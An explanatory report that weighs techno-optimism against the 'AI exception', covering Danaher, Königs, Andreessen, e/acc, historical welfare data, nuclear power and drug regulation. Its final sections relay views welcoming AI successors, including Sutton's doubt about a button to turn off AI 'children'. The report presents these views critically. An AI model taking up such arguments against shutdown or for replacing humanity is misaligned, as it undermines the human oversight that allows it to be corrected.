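# Techno-optimism and the case for making an exception of advanced AI

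## What is techno-optimism?

Techno-optimism is the view that we can expect technology, as a whole, to make the world better. People who hold it tend to want more power stations, quicker approval of medicines and fewer rules that hinder building. Some of them make an exception for advanced AI. Suppose a woman wants a hundred new nuclear reactors, enough housing to bring rents down and faster drug trials, but also wants governments to stop companies from building machines far more intelligent than any human. She might be a techno-optimist with one reservation, or she might not be a techno-optimist at all, since many enthusiasts expect the most from the very technology she opposes. The answer depends on what "techno-optimist" means, and people who use the word disagree about that.

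Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, unlike a narrow tool such as a program that reads X-rays. It includes superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. The woman's combination of views has no settled name, so this report uses "the AI exception" to mean supporting technology in general but opposing the fast development of advanced AI.

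### Danaher and Königs on the definition

When a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, about climate change in 2019, he said that "you can invent your way out of any box". The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), takes the remark as a classic example of techno-optimism and tries to work out exactly what a techno-optimist is committed to.

Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. By a stance he means a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person keeps up over time. He reaches this definition by reversing Paul Prescott's analysis of pessimism as a commitment to the view that the bad prevails. Danaher wants a concept with enough structure to argue about, and he does not claim to record how people ordinarily talk.

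Danaher rejects the obvious alternative definition, that an optimist is someone who expects things to get better. Suppose that life is on balance bad, and that the future is just as bad except that everyone gets one more ice cream a week. That future is an improvement, but it hardly gives anyone grounds for optimism. Requiring a *substantial* improvement would mean specifying how much is enough, and Danaher thinks any threshold is arbitrary unless it marks the point where good comes to outweigh bad. He also objects that "better" requires a comparison, so someone who lives in a very good world but notices that a slightly better one was possible would have to count as a pessimist.

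The view comes in different strengths, and Danaher gives three by way of illustration, adding that people can mix the columns.

| Form | How far the good prevails | How sure this is | What technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | It is necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
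| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | It is important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

He concludes that nobody knows enough about future technologies to defend the strong form, but that a modest form can be defended.

Peter Königs, also a philosopher, answered Danaher in the same year and took up the rival definition that Danaher had dismissed. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist. Yet on Danaher's definition we cannot tell whether she is one without knowing whether she thinks good outweighs bad in the world, and she may never have considered the matter. The problem is worse for single technologies. A person can be optimistic about the gene-editing tool CRISPR because she expects it to do more good than harm, without expecting it to determine whether good outweighs bad in the world. One could keep Danaher's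 threshold for technology as a whole and drop it for single technologies, but Königs calls that ad hoc.

Königs's best argument also answers a possible reply from Danaher, that he never meant to follow ordinary speech. Königs argues that people want to know whether optimism about technology is justified because they have to decide whether to let development continue, regulate it, halt it or even reverse it. To decide that, they need to know whether technology will make things better or worse. He thinks that whether the world will then be good on balance is a separate question with little practical importance.

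Nobody knows for certain what a technology will do, so the bare idea of improvement is still not enough to define optimism. Königs therefore defines it using an "impact/probability distribution", which sets out a technology's possible outcomes and how good and how likely each one is. A techno-optimist believes that the distribution is favourable for technology as a whole, while an optimist about one technology believes that it is favourable for that technology. A distribution is favourable if we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo.

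Königs tries the definition on three imaginary technologies:

- The net impact is certain to be positive. Optimism is in order.
- There is a high probability of a significant net benefit and a small probability of a negligible net harm. Optimism is in order here as well.
- There is a probability of about 80 per cent that the technology does good on balance, and of about 20 per cent that it ends in human extinction. The distribution is unfavourable, and anyone who holds these beliefs is a pessimist about the technology, although she thinks that it will probably turn out well.

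Königs remarks that if somebody told us to be optimistic about AI because it had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, we would take it for a cynical joke. He stipulates his percentages to make the case easy, and they do not estimate the danger from any real system. He leaves open how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI.

The refined definition answers one of Danaher's complaints. Königs compares the arrival of a technology with the status quo, so nobody becomes a pessimist merely by imagining a better world. He does have to accept that a device that harmlessly gave everyone one more ice cream a week would have a favourable distribution, and that anyone who believed in it would be an optimist about it. That verdict sounds odd for a civilisation but quite natural for a device. Since the dispute over AI is about whether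 to build a particular thing, Königs's definition fits it better.

### Andreessen's manifesto and accelerationism

Outside philosophy, the best-known techno-optimist is Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) sets out his views in a long series of short declarations, many of which begin "We believe".

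Andreessen holds that everything good follows from economic growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can last as a source of growth, because developed societies are losing population and resources are limited. He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. His precedents include the Green Revolution for starvation and vaccines for pandemics. Such successes are the main evidence for all forms of techno-optimism, from weak to strong.

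In Andreessen's account, markets direct technological development. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it, and that prices pass it on to people who can use it. He also argues that invention for profit mostly benefits others, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its economic value and the rest of society gets the other 98. The estimate describes how the benefits are divided but does not measure the harms, so it cannot show that any given technology is worth having.

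Technology and markets form what Andreessen, following the philosopher Nick Land, calls the techno-capital machine. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend on new wants, entrepreneurs invent things to satisfy those wants, and the spiral continues upward forever. His word for driving this process is accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In current use, an accelerationist is someone who thinks that people should develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The word has an older sense in political theory, where accelerationists wanted to intensify capitalism to transform society and, in some versions, to move beyond capitalism altogether.

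The machine runs on intelligence and energy, which gives AI a special place in techno-optimism. Andreessen calls AI a universal problem solver and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". He defended the line soon afterwards in an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, using Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. On this view, we notice the harm that a technology does but not the deaths that occur because nobody invented the cure.

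Bastiat's point is sound, but Andreessen's conclusion also requires the premise that AI will save more lives than it takes. Someone who accepted Königs's 20 per cent chance that AI will end humanity could fully count the unseen deaths caused by delay and still want to wait, because the people AI might kill are also unseen.

Andreessen does not weigh that possibility in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, along with sustainability, tech ethics and the Precautionary Principle. He described that principle to Pethokoukis as the idea that no new technology should be allowed until someone has proved it harmless, a test he thinks would have stopped nearly everything since fire. The news site Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, noted that the manifesto never uses the words "unintended consequences"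 and that early investors in AI such as Andreessen stand to gain a great deal from the technology. This financial interest is a reason to check his premises, but it does not make them false.

The manifesto is closely related to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The technology site 404 Media, in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, placed Andreessen at the extreme end of that movement, noting that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of its anonymous leaders. The reasoning in the movement's early texts is stranger than Andreessen's. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the pseudonymous beff starts from thermodynamics, arguing that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy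 and turn it into entropy. Beff claims that life is one such arrangement, that intelligence is a faster one, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence, so people should lean into the "will of the universe" and help the process accelerate. Beff professes no particular allegiance to biological life and expects consciousness to move into other materials as it spreads to the stars, whereas Andreessen insists that the machines work for us.

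The inference is weak because a tendency in physics, if it exists, is not by itself a reason to assist it. A reader who commented under the notes compared the argument to a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem has a use for her nitrogen.

Andreessen still holds the views he set out in 2023. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), he and his co-founder discussed the essay on their firm's podcast, and the firm re-released the episode on 1 January 2026. His audience now includes the American government. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), relays a Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call the firm before they do anything related to AI. Andreessen also thinks the future he wrote about has begun. Hale (2026), in *We crossed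 that about 3 months ago*, reported his claim on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had already reached human level. If he is right, the advanced AI that opponents object to already exists.

### Four questions in one word

Disputes over techno-optimism often involve several questions at once, including whether the optimism concerns technology as a whole or a single technology. Danaher finds the claim about technology as a whole more interesting, and he defines that whole as all the processes by which a society produces technology, rather than a collection of gadgets. Königs's definition applies at either level. The writer at 404 Media professes to love hammers, indoor plumbing and the Nintendo Switch, and agrees that technology can make the future better than the past, but rejects what Andreessen says about AI regulation.

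Andreessen resists the separation. He told Pethokoukis that these disputes "aren't about the individual technologies" but about how to order society, and that if he knows your opinion on nuclear power, he basically knows all your other political views. The woman who wants a hundred reactors is a counterexample, because she agrees with him about fission and disagrees about AI. His rule of thumb might still hold for most people, but that would show only that these opinions tend to occur together, not that they depend on one another.

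Optimism can also be a forecast or a call to action. For Königs, it is a belief about outcomes and their probabilities. Danaher also wants it to motivate people to act. In his modest version of techno-optimism, he argues that it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. People who believe they can bring this about are more likely to try, so he thinks they should cultivate the belief and act on it. To support the step from belief to success, he cites research on patients with HIV and breast cancer, in which those who believed in their own capacity to do well tended to have better outcomes. Those patients were individuals managing their own lives, and Danaher extends the finding to humanity as a whole without the same kind of evidence.

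Andreessen ends his manifesto by citing the physicist David Deutsch, who says we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and we are all responsible for it. A person can accept that duty while thinking a good outcome is unlikely. She can even fulfill it by campaigning against superintelligence, if she believes people can still choose.

Another question is whether progress happens by itself. Danaher loosely describes techno-determinism as the view that at least some technological development is beyond human control, and he suspects that optimists drift towards it because human choices are too messy to support a confident prediction. Andreessen wavers. He describes a machine that spirals upward without end, yet he told Pethokoukis that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, approved no new plant for forty years. If one agency can hold back an industry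 for that long, the spiral depends a good deal on human cooperation. Beff is more consistent and regards accurate control of such a complex system as practically impossible. Anyone who believed that strictly would have little use for the AI exception, since campaigning for it would be futile if nobody could steer AI's development.

Finally, calling technology "good" may mean that it is good on average or in every case. Danaher gives the example of the nuclear bomb. He knows the argument that mutual deterrence limited wars between great powers, but still thinks it a stretch to call the bomb good all things considered. An optimist about technology as a whole can agree with him. Andreessen doesn't claim that every effect of every invention is good either. In the interview, he calls technologies double-edged swords and grants that all new ones bring risks. But he applies one rule to every technology,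 which is that people should go ahead, harness the good and deal with the bad. This rule assumes that someone will survive to deal with the bad.

### How the definitions classify the AI exception

On Danaher's definition, the woman who wants reactors but not superintelligence can easily be an optimist about the present if she thinks that the good prevails today and that electricity and medicine have much to do with it. Optimism about the future is harder for her, because Danaher means technology as a whole, including advanced AI. If she thinks that companies will probably build superintelligence and that it will probably kill everyone, she cannot also think that the good will probably prevail. Danaher allows that someone can be optimistic about the present and pessimistic about the future. If she thinks instead that people can stop superintelligence and continue developing other technology,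 she fits his modest version of techno-optimism fairly well, since he makes optimism conditional on institutions that select which ideas to turn into machines.

Königs would call her an optimist about reactors and drugs. He would call her a pessimist about superintelligence if she put the odds of a good outcome at anything like 80 to 20, even though she would think that outcome likely. Her optimism about technology as a whole depends on how confident she is that governments will prevent superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence, once built, carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction. If she is sure that someone will build it, technology as a whole carries at least that chance too, and she is a techno-pessimist by the standard Königs applied to his third case, despite her optimism about reactors. If she thinks governments have an even chance of preventing it, the risk from superintelligence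 falls to 10 per cent, and if she is confident that they will succeed, it falls close to zero.

By Andreessen's standard, she is not a techno-optimist. He would like her energy policy, since he calls nuclear fission a silver bullet and regrets that the United States never built the thousand plants President Nixon proposed in 1973. But she wants to slow AI, which he says would lead to deaths, and her reason is on his list of enemy ideas. His manifesto would count her among the people "captured" by such ideas, to whom techno-optimists must explain that the future is bright.

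## Why do techno-optimists think technological progress is good on the whole?

The general case for techno-optimism is an argument from history. Defenders seldom set it out formally, but its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

1. Over the past two centuries, human life has become far better by measures that nearly everyone cares about, such as how long people live and whether they have enough to eat.
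2. Most of that improvement would not have happened without new technology, and technology did less harm than good along the way.
3. Future technology, taken as a whole, will probably resemble past technology in this respect.
4. So we can expect technology to keep making the world better.

Optimists usually add that if technology does this much good, people who block or delay it do harm, even though nobody can name the victims. Few people dispute that technology does this much good, and most of the political argument is about whether blocking or delaying it does harm.

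### The record

Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025), which compiles demographers' estimates, puts global life expectancy at birth at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. This is the average age newborns would reach if that year's death rates applied throughout their lives. High infant mortality lowered the 1900 figure, so it does not mean that adults commonly died at 32. But fewer infant deaths explain only part of the gain, since people of every age can now expect to live longer. Life expectancy has more than doubled in every region, despite sharp drops during the Chinese famine of the Great Leap Forward, the AIDS epidemic and COVID-19.

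Children gained the most. Our World in Data gathered historical estimates and found that about half of all children died in societies as different as hunter-gatherer bands and farming empires. In 1950, 23 per cent of children worldwide still died before their fifth birthday. The share is now 3.6 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost one billion children have died globally since 1950*.

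The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. Daniel Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates for the Bank that about 60 per cent of the world's population was that poor in 1950 and that about 10 per cent is today. The early figures are less certain than the later ones, because few countries ran household surveys then and Mahler has to work backwards from economic growth. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of extremely poor people at 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026, although the world's population grew by billions in between.

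Progress has slowed on two of these measures. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60 per cent since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Mahler projects that extreme poverty will rise to about 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stay on their present paths. Invention continued after 2015, so the slowdown counts against the view that new technology improves lives by itself.

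### How much of the improvement is due to technology?

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much a single technology has contributed. Epidemiologists who modelled vaccination since 1974 concluded that it had prevented 154 million deaths and accounted for 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality worldwide and 52 per cent in Africa.

It is much harder to give a percentage for technology as a whole, and there may not be a meaningful one. A child who would die without a vaccine would also die without the health service that keeps it cold, carries it to the village and injects it. If we give each full credit for preventing the death, the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy* credits medicine, public health and living standards together and does not try to divide the gain among them.

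Institutions make a very large difference among places that could all use the same technology today. WHO estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, most from causes that cheap, proven treatments can prevent. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 58 per cent of the deaths. Infectious diseases caused 54 per cent of under-five deaths there, but only 9 per cent in Europe and Northern America. The same vaccines and antibiotics could be used in both regions, which differ in their clinics, roads and budgets. Poverty follows a similar pattern. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

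Technology matters just as much when we compare the present with the past. Before modern medicine, children in wealthy, well-governed societies died at about the same rate as children elsewhere. However well Rome or Song China was governed, it could not have vaccinated children against measles, because nobody had invented the vaccine.

This is consistent with the second premise, which claims only that the improvement needed technology, not that technology was enough. The premise is better supported for health than for poverty. The World Bank attributes most of the fall in poverty since 1990 to economic growth in East and South Asia. The change there was largely in policy, since countries often adopted machines and methods that richer countries had used for decades.

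Some progress has little to do with technology. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) counts voting and civil rights among the biggest advances in the history of civilisation. Nielsen, a scientist, admires technology and feels uneasy about arguments for slowing it, but he warns against equating technological progress with human progress. He notes that people have sometimes made progress by giving up a technology, such as asbestos.

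### The cost of delay

Andreessen's argument about unseen deaths is an example of what economists call opportunity cost, the value of what we give up by choosing something else. A post on the economics website Econlib (2007) argued that the progress we miss by not allowing change is as much a cost as the losses we see.

Such a loss can be large. In a rough calculation, Our World in Data (2025) found that 132 million more children would have died between 1990 and 2021 if the child mortality rate had stayed at its 1990 level of 9.3 per cent. By 2021, about 5 million children were dying each year instead of more than 12 million.

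Suppose the whole improvement had arrived one year late, so that each year's children faced the previous year's death rate. The number of extra deaths in any one year would have been modest, but by 2021 the total would have reached about 7 million. Hardly anyone would have noticed, because child mortality would still have fallen year after year. This figure assumes a delay in everything that lowered mortality, including clean water and nurses' wages, so delaying technology alone would have caused fewer deaths.

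Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has this kind of loss in mind when he writes, in a passage Nielsen quotes, that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". The argument assumes that the delayed technology is good. If governments had delayed leaded petrol by ten years, they would have spared many people from lead poisoning, and those people, like the victims of other delays, would never have known it. We therefore cannot tell whether a delay was harmful without knowing what the technology does.

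### Nuclear power

Techno-optimists often cite nuclear power, where they think fear of the technology has killed far more people than the technology itself. A fair comparison of energy sources has to count deaths per unit of electricity, because the world uses far more coal than uranium. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates how many people would die if a single source supplied all the electricity for a hypothetical European town that uses one terawatt-hour a year.

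In the right-hand column below, we apply their rates to the hundred reactors that the woman in our earlier example wants. We assume that each reactor has a capacity of one gigawatt and runs 90 per cent of the time, so together they produce about 790 terawatt-hours a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for the output of a hundred reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 20,000 |
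| Oil | 18 | 14,000 |
| Gas | 3 | 2,400 |
| Hydropower | 1 | 800 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 32 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 24 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 16 |

Most deaths from coal come from air pollution. Our World in Data (2026) takes its rates for fossil fuels from a 2007 study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, and its nuclear rate includes deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. People still argue about how many cancers Chernobyl caused, but the ranking does not depend on the answer. If the true nuclear rate were a hundred times higher, it would equal the rate for gas and still be about an eighth of the rate for coal. The table leaves out deaths from climate change, which would make fossil fuels look worse.

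The number of people who died because countries did not build more reactors depends mainly on what they burned instead. If coal plants supplied the electricity that a hundred reactors would have produced, the table implies about 20,000 deaths a year, though cleaner modern coal plants would cause fewer. If gas plants supplied it, the figure is about 2,400 a year. These are estimates for a hypothetical fleet, but even the gas estimate is a hundred times the number of deaths expected from the reactors.

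In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text, blames the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He says they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove its costs ever higher, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough.

That principle is an exaggerated version of a real one. American regulators require plants to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and critics complain that this standard has no natural limit, because any money the industry saves could pay for another safeguard. A utility also pays most of a reactor's cost before it sells any electricity, so each extra year of construction adds interest. Rule changes during construction can force builders to redo finished work.

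Other factors besides regulation also held back nuclear power. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and high interest rates would have hurt slow, expensive projects under any rules. Aaronson gives no figures to separate these causes, and he probably goes too far when he says that the activists "created the conditions for the climate catastrophe of today". Coal was cheap, and countries with little or no anti-nuclear movement burned it too. It is much easier to defend the more modest claim that opposition to reactors kept coal plants running and that people died as a result.

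### Aaronson's warning to opponents of AI

Aaronson wrote his essay in February 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old and some critics wanted companies to withdraw such systems or stop improving them. He says he constantly thinks about the anti-nuclear activists. They believed they were saving the world from weapons and meltdowns, and he has never read of one who had doubts. He writes that their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be". He wants people who are equally certain about AI to consider that they may be making the same mistake.

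He adds that the warming from fossil fuels might turn out to be the only thing that prevents another ice age, in which case the activists would have saved civilisation after all. He doesn't seem to think this likely, but he uses it to explain why he distrusts every detailed story about the coming decades, whether it ends in utopia or in extinction. One of his readers commented that many people at the time expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen decades more of fossil fuels.

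Aaronson uses the nuclear story to warn against confidence, both in a technology's supporters and in its opponents. It doesn't show that AI is safe, and he doesn't claim that it does. He grants that if someone believes AI is likely to wipe out humanity, nothing else is relevant. His "Faust parameter", as he calls it, is the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2 per cent. A reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI below 30 per cent, in which case Aaronson should by his own standard oppose it. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and nuclear power's safety record cannot settle that.

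### Medical research and drug approval

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power and sees the same pattern in medicine. Institutional review boards are committees that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Alexander claims that fear of a handful of deaths from unethical research has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because the boards delay research that would have saved lives. He cites a forthcoming book for the claim and gives no data of his own, so the number is best treated as his opinion. (He makes an exception for advanced AI all the same.)

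Critics of drug regulators make a similar complaint about incentives. An official who approves a drug that kills people may lose her job, because the victims can be identified. If she delays a good drug for a year, she is less likely to be blamed, because the patients who die never learn that it could have saved them. An official who tries to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious, even if she means well.

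But caution is sometimes right. In the early 1960s, the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Her refusal spared thousands of American children the severe birth defects the drug caused.

Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it. A year-long review that catches the bad drug would save those 5,000 people, but 9,000 others would die waiting for the good drugs, so patients would be better off without the review. If the bad drug would kill 20,000, the review is well worth having. Most of the drugs are good in both cases, but the review is worthwhile only if the bad one would kill enough people.

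### The precautionary and proactionary principles

Many opponents of risky technologies appeal to the precautionary principle, which grew out of the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy and has no single agreed wording. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists drew up later in the decade, goes further. It calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, drops the condition about cost, and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents.

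Andreessen's version of the precautionary principle, which bans any technology until someone proves it harmless, is stronger than either declaration, and much stronger than the one governments signed at Rio. The Rio wording covers only serious or irreversible damage and allows for costs, so a regulator could follow it and still approve nuclear reactors.

The strong versions forbid taking unproven risks, but restrictions carry risks too, so a strict reading rules out every option. Reactors might melt down, coal smoke kills people, and a hospital without electricity cannot treat its patients. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned of this "paralysing effect", according to an OECD discussion of the principle's critics. In practice, people escape the paralysis by looking at some risks and ignoring others, usually the risks of leaving things as they are.

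Max More offers an alternative in *The Proactionary Principle*. More is a philosopher of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, and he drafted the principle after his Extropy Institute's 2004 online summit. He asks decision-makers to weigh the harm a restriction would do, including the opportunities it would close off, as well as the risks of the technology. He also asks them to treat natural risks, such as infection, the same way as man-made ones. He thinks they should restrict a technology only if its possible harm is both reasonably probable and severe, and that any restriction should be proportionate. The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that they should set a date for reconsidering each decision.

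Much of this is good cost-benefit analysis, and it would have helped nuclear power. A regulator who had to list the deaths from coal beside the deaths from meltdowns would have struggled to justify rules that kept reactors from opening. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, similarly argues on his blog The Technium that inaction does harm that may become visible only over time.

More objects that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on innovators, but his own principle isn't neutral, since it puts the burden on anyone who proposes a restriction. He also wants known threats to take precedence over hypothetical ones. That is sensible when the known threat is malaria and the hypothetical one is a trace of pesticide on an apple, but less so for a new kind of disaster, which stays hypothetical until the first time it happens. More partly guards against this by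 giving irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, but he does not explain what to do when an irreversible harm is also hypothetical.

### Objections to the general case

One objection is that people get used to whatever they have, so new wants replace old ones and nobody ends up more satisfied. Danaher calls this the treadmill critique. According to Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, he replies that some goods, such as longer lives and fewer life-threatening illnesses, don't lose their value in this way. That seems right. A parent may soon take a faster phone for granted, but their child's recovery from pneumonia is worth no less to them because their neighbours' children recovered too. The objection is stronger against consumer goods, and so against Andreessen's picture of an economy that keeps growing by satisfying one new want after another.

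Another objection is that growth uses up the natural world it depends on. Danaher replies that production becomes less wasteful over time. A drinks can took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. But the environmental impact depends on the total used, and if people buy seven times as many cans, they use more aluminium than before. The energy figures above give optimists a stronger reply, because the sources that kill the fewest people per unit of electricity also emit little carbon. Still, fossil fuels powered much of the improvement recorded so far, and the harm from burning them continues. Mahler lists vulnerability to climate change among the things that keep countries poor, with Kenya and Pakistan among those most threatened.

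In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticize the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", in which better machines make workers more productive, employers compete to hire them, and wages rise for everyone. They argue that this happens only if the technology makes additional workers worth hiring, rather than merely replacing them, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

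They can point to plenty of cases in which one condition or the other was not met. Medieval lords and the Church took most of the gains from better mills and farming. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, made planters in the American South rich and helped slavery spread. In the early British factories, wages barely rose for decades while hours grew longer. Life improved for workers later in the nineteenth century, when they formed unions and won the vote, and when industries such as the railways created new kinds of work.

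An optimist might answer with Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep very little of the value they create. But the estimate doesn't measure how the rest is divided among other people, such as a mill owner who bought a machine and the workers whose wages he cut.

Mortality figures are better evidence than average income that ordinary people have benefited. A few billionaires can raise average income, but no one lives long enough to noticeably raise the world's average life expectancy. For that average to rise from 32 to 73 years, billions of ordinary people had to live longer. The number of people in extreme poverty has the same advantage as a measure, since each person counts once.

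Acemoglu and Johnson can accept all this. They agree that most people are better off than their ancestors, and they credit workers and citizens who organised and forced elites to share the gains. They disagree with optimists who think the gains are shared automatically. Danaher is not one of these optimists, since his modest techno-optimism depends on good institutions. Their objection applies much better to Andreessen, who trusts markets to spread the benefits.

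### What the record can establish

The record supports the claim that the technologies of the past two centuries, taken together, have so far done much more good than harm. Alexander lists leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide among the failures, but he calls technology a great bet anyway. One can agree with him and still think that leaded petrol should never have gone on sale.

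We can use the average to predict a technology's effects when we know nothing else about it, but we usually know more. Someone who has read the table of death rates doesn't need the average to judge nuclear reactors, and it would be foolish to judge nerve gas by the average. How well the average predicts the effects of advanced AI depends on how closely AI resembles the technologies that were averaged.

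Governments also restrained those technologies as they developed. They licensed drugs, inspected boilers and aircraft, and took lead out of petrol. Some of this restraint was harmful, probably including that on nuclear power, and some prevented harm that would have lowered the average. The fall in child deaths is therefore evidence for technology as societies managed it, with courts, safety rules and occasional bans. It is much weaker evidence for Andreessen's rule of going ahead with everything and dealing with the bad afterwards, because no society has tried that for long enough to show how it turns out.

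## Is technological progress good without conditions?

Someone can agree that technology has done far more good than harm and still think it did so only because certain conditions held. For example, for most of history no invention could kill everyone. If such a condition stops holding, technology's good record gives us much less reason to want more progress. Even Andreessen attaches a condition of sorts, since he insists that the machines work for us. Anyone who calls progress good whatever happens has to drop that condition, as a few people are willing to do.

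### Growth as the goal

Most people value growth for what it does for people, so they would want less of it if it began to harm them. In their joint notes, the pseudonymous writers beff and bayeslord instead pursue the growth of civilisation for its own sake, by which they mean its ability to find free energy and use it on a larger and larger scale.

They borrow part of their case from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They argue by analogy that a civilisation in which many companies and countries try different things should adapt faster than one in which regulators choose for everybody. Beff adds that humans would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared the new species branching off from it, and that we should not now stop the next branch. But fitness in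 Fisher's theorem only means success in leaving offspring, which can harm others, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Someone who thinks growth is good even if it leaves no humans alive must value intelligence or civilisation for its own sake, whoever has it. They must also care little what it is used for, since a civilisation could capture a great deal of energy and use it to make its members miserable. Beff does not go quite that far, because he wants consciousness to spread as well as intelligence. He tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, because he expects conscious ones to outcompete them as they evolve.

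His view depends on this factual claim. If he is wrong, growth could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing, and he would have no reason to welcome them. He offers no evidence beyond the general appeal to thermodynamics. Chess programs already beat every human player, though hardly anyone believes they feel anything, so consciousness does not seem to help with every task.

Growth as a goal also rules out some technologies. An engineered plague that destroyed civilisation before machines could maintain themselves would end growth permanently. A single superintelligence that took over the world might end the variety that Beff thinks adaptation depends on. Even an accelerationist who cares only about growth therefore has to ask how likely such outcomes are.

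### Machines as descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, reaches a similar position without appealing to thermodynamics. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future machines with human-level intelligence are "literally our descendants", and that people who fear them as rivals misunderstand evolution.

Hanson uses the word "genes" for whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks most human genes have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. People want AIs that can share their world, so developers are giving them tendencies to express and value things such as friendship, music, law and liberty. When those AIs help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these traits on. AIs will therefore carry our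 genes forward, which makes them our descendants, and natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even when those descendants are very strange.

He compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. He says it makes no sense to take Earth's side against space before anyone lives there, because the settlers would be our descendants too.

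Others in the field share his attitude. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also likens AIs to children. According to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

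The view that AI should replace humanity remains rare. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

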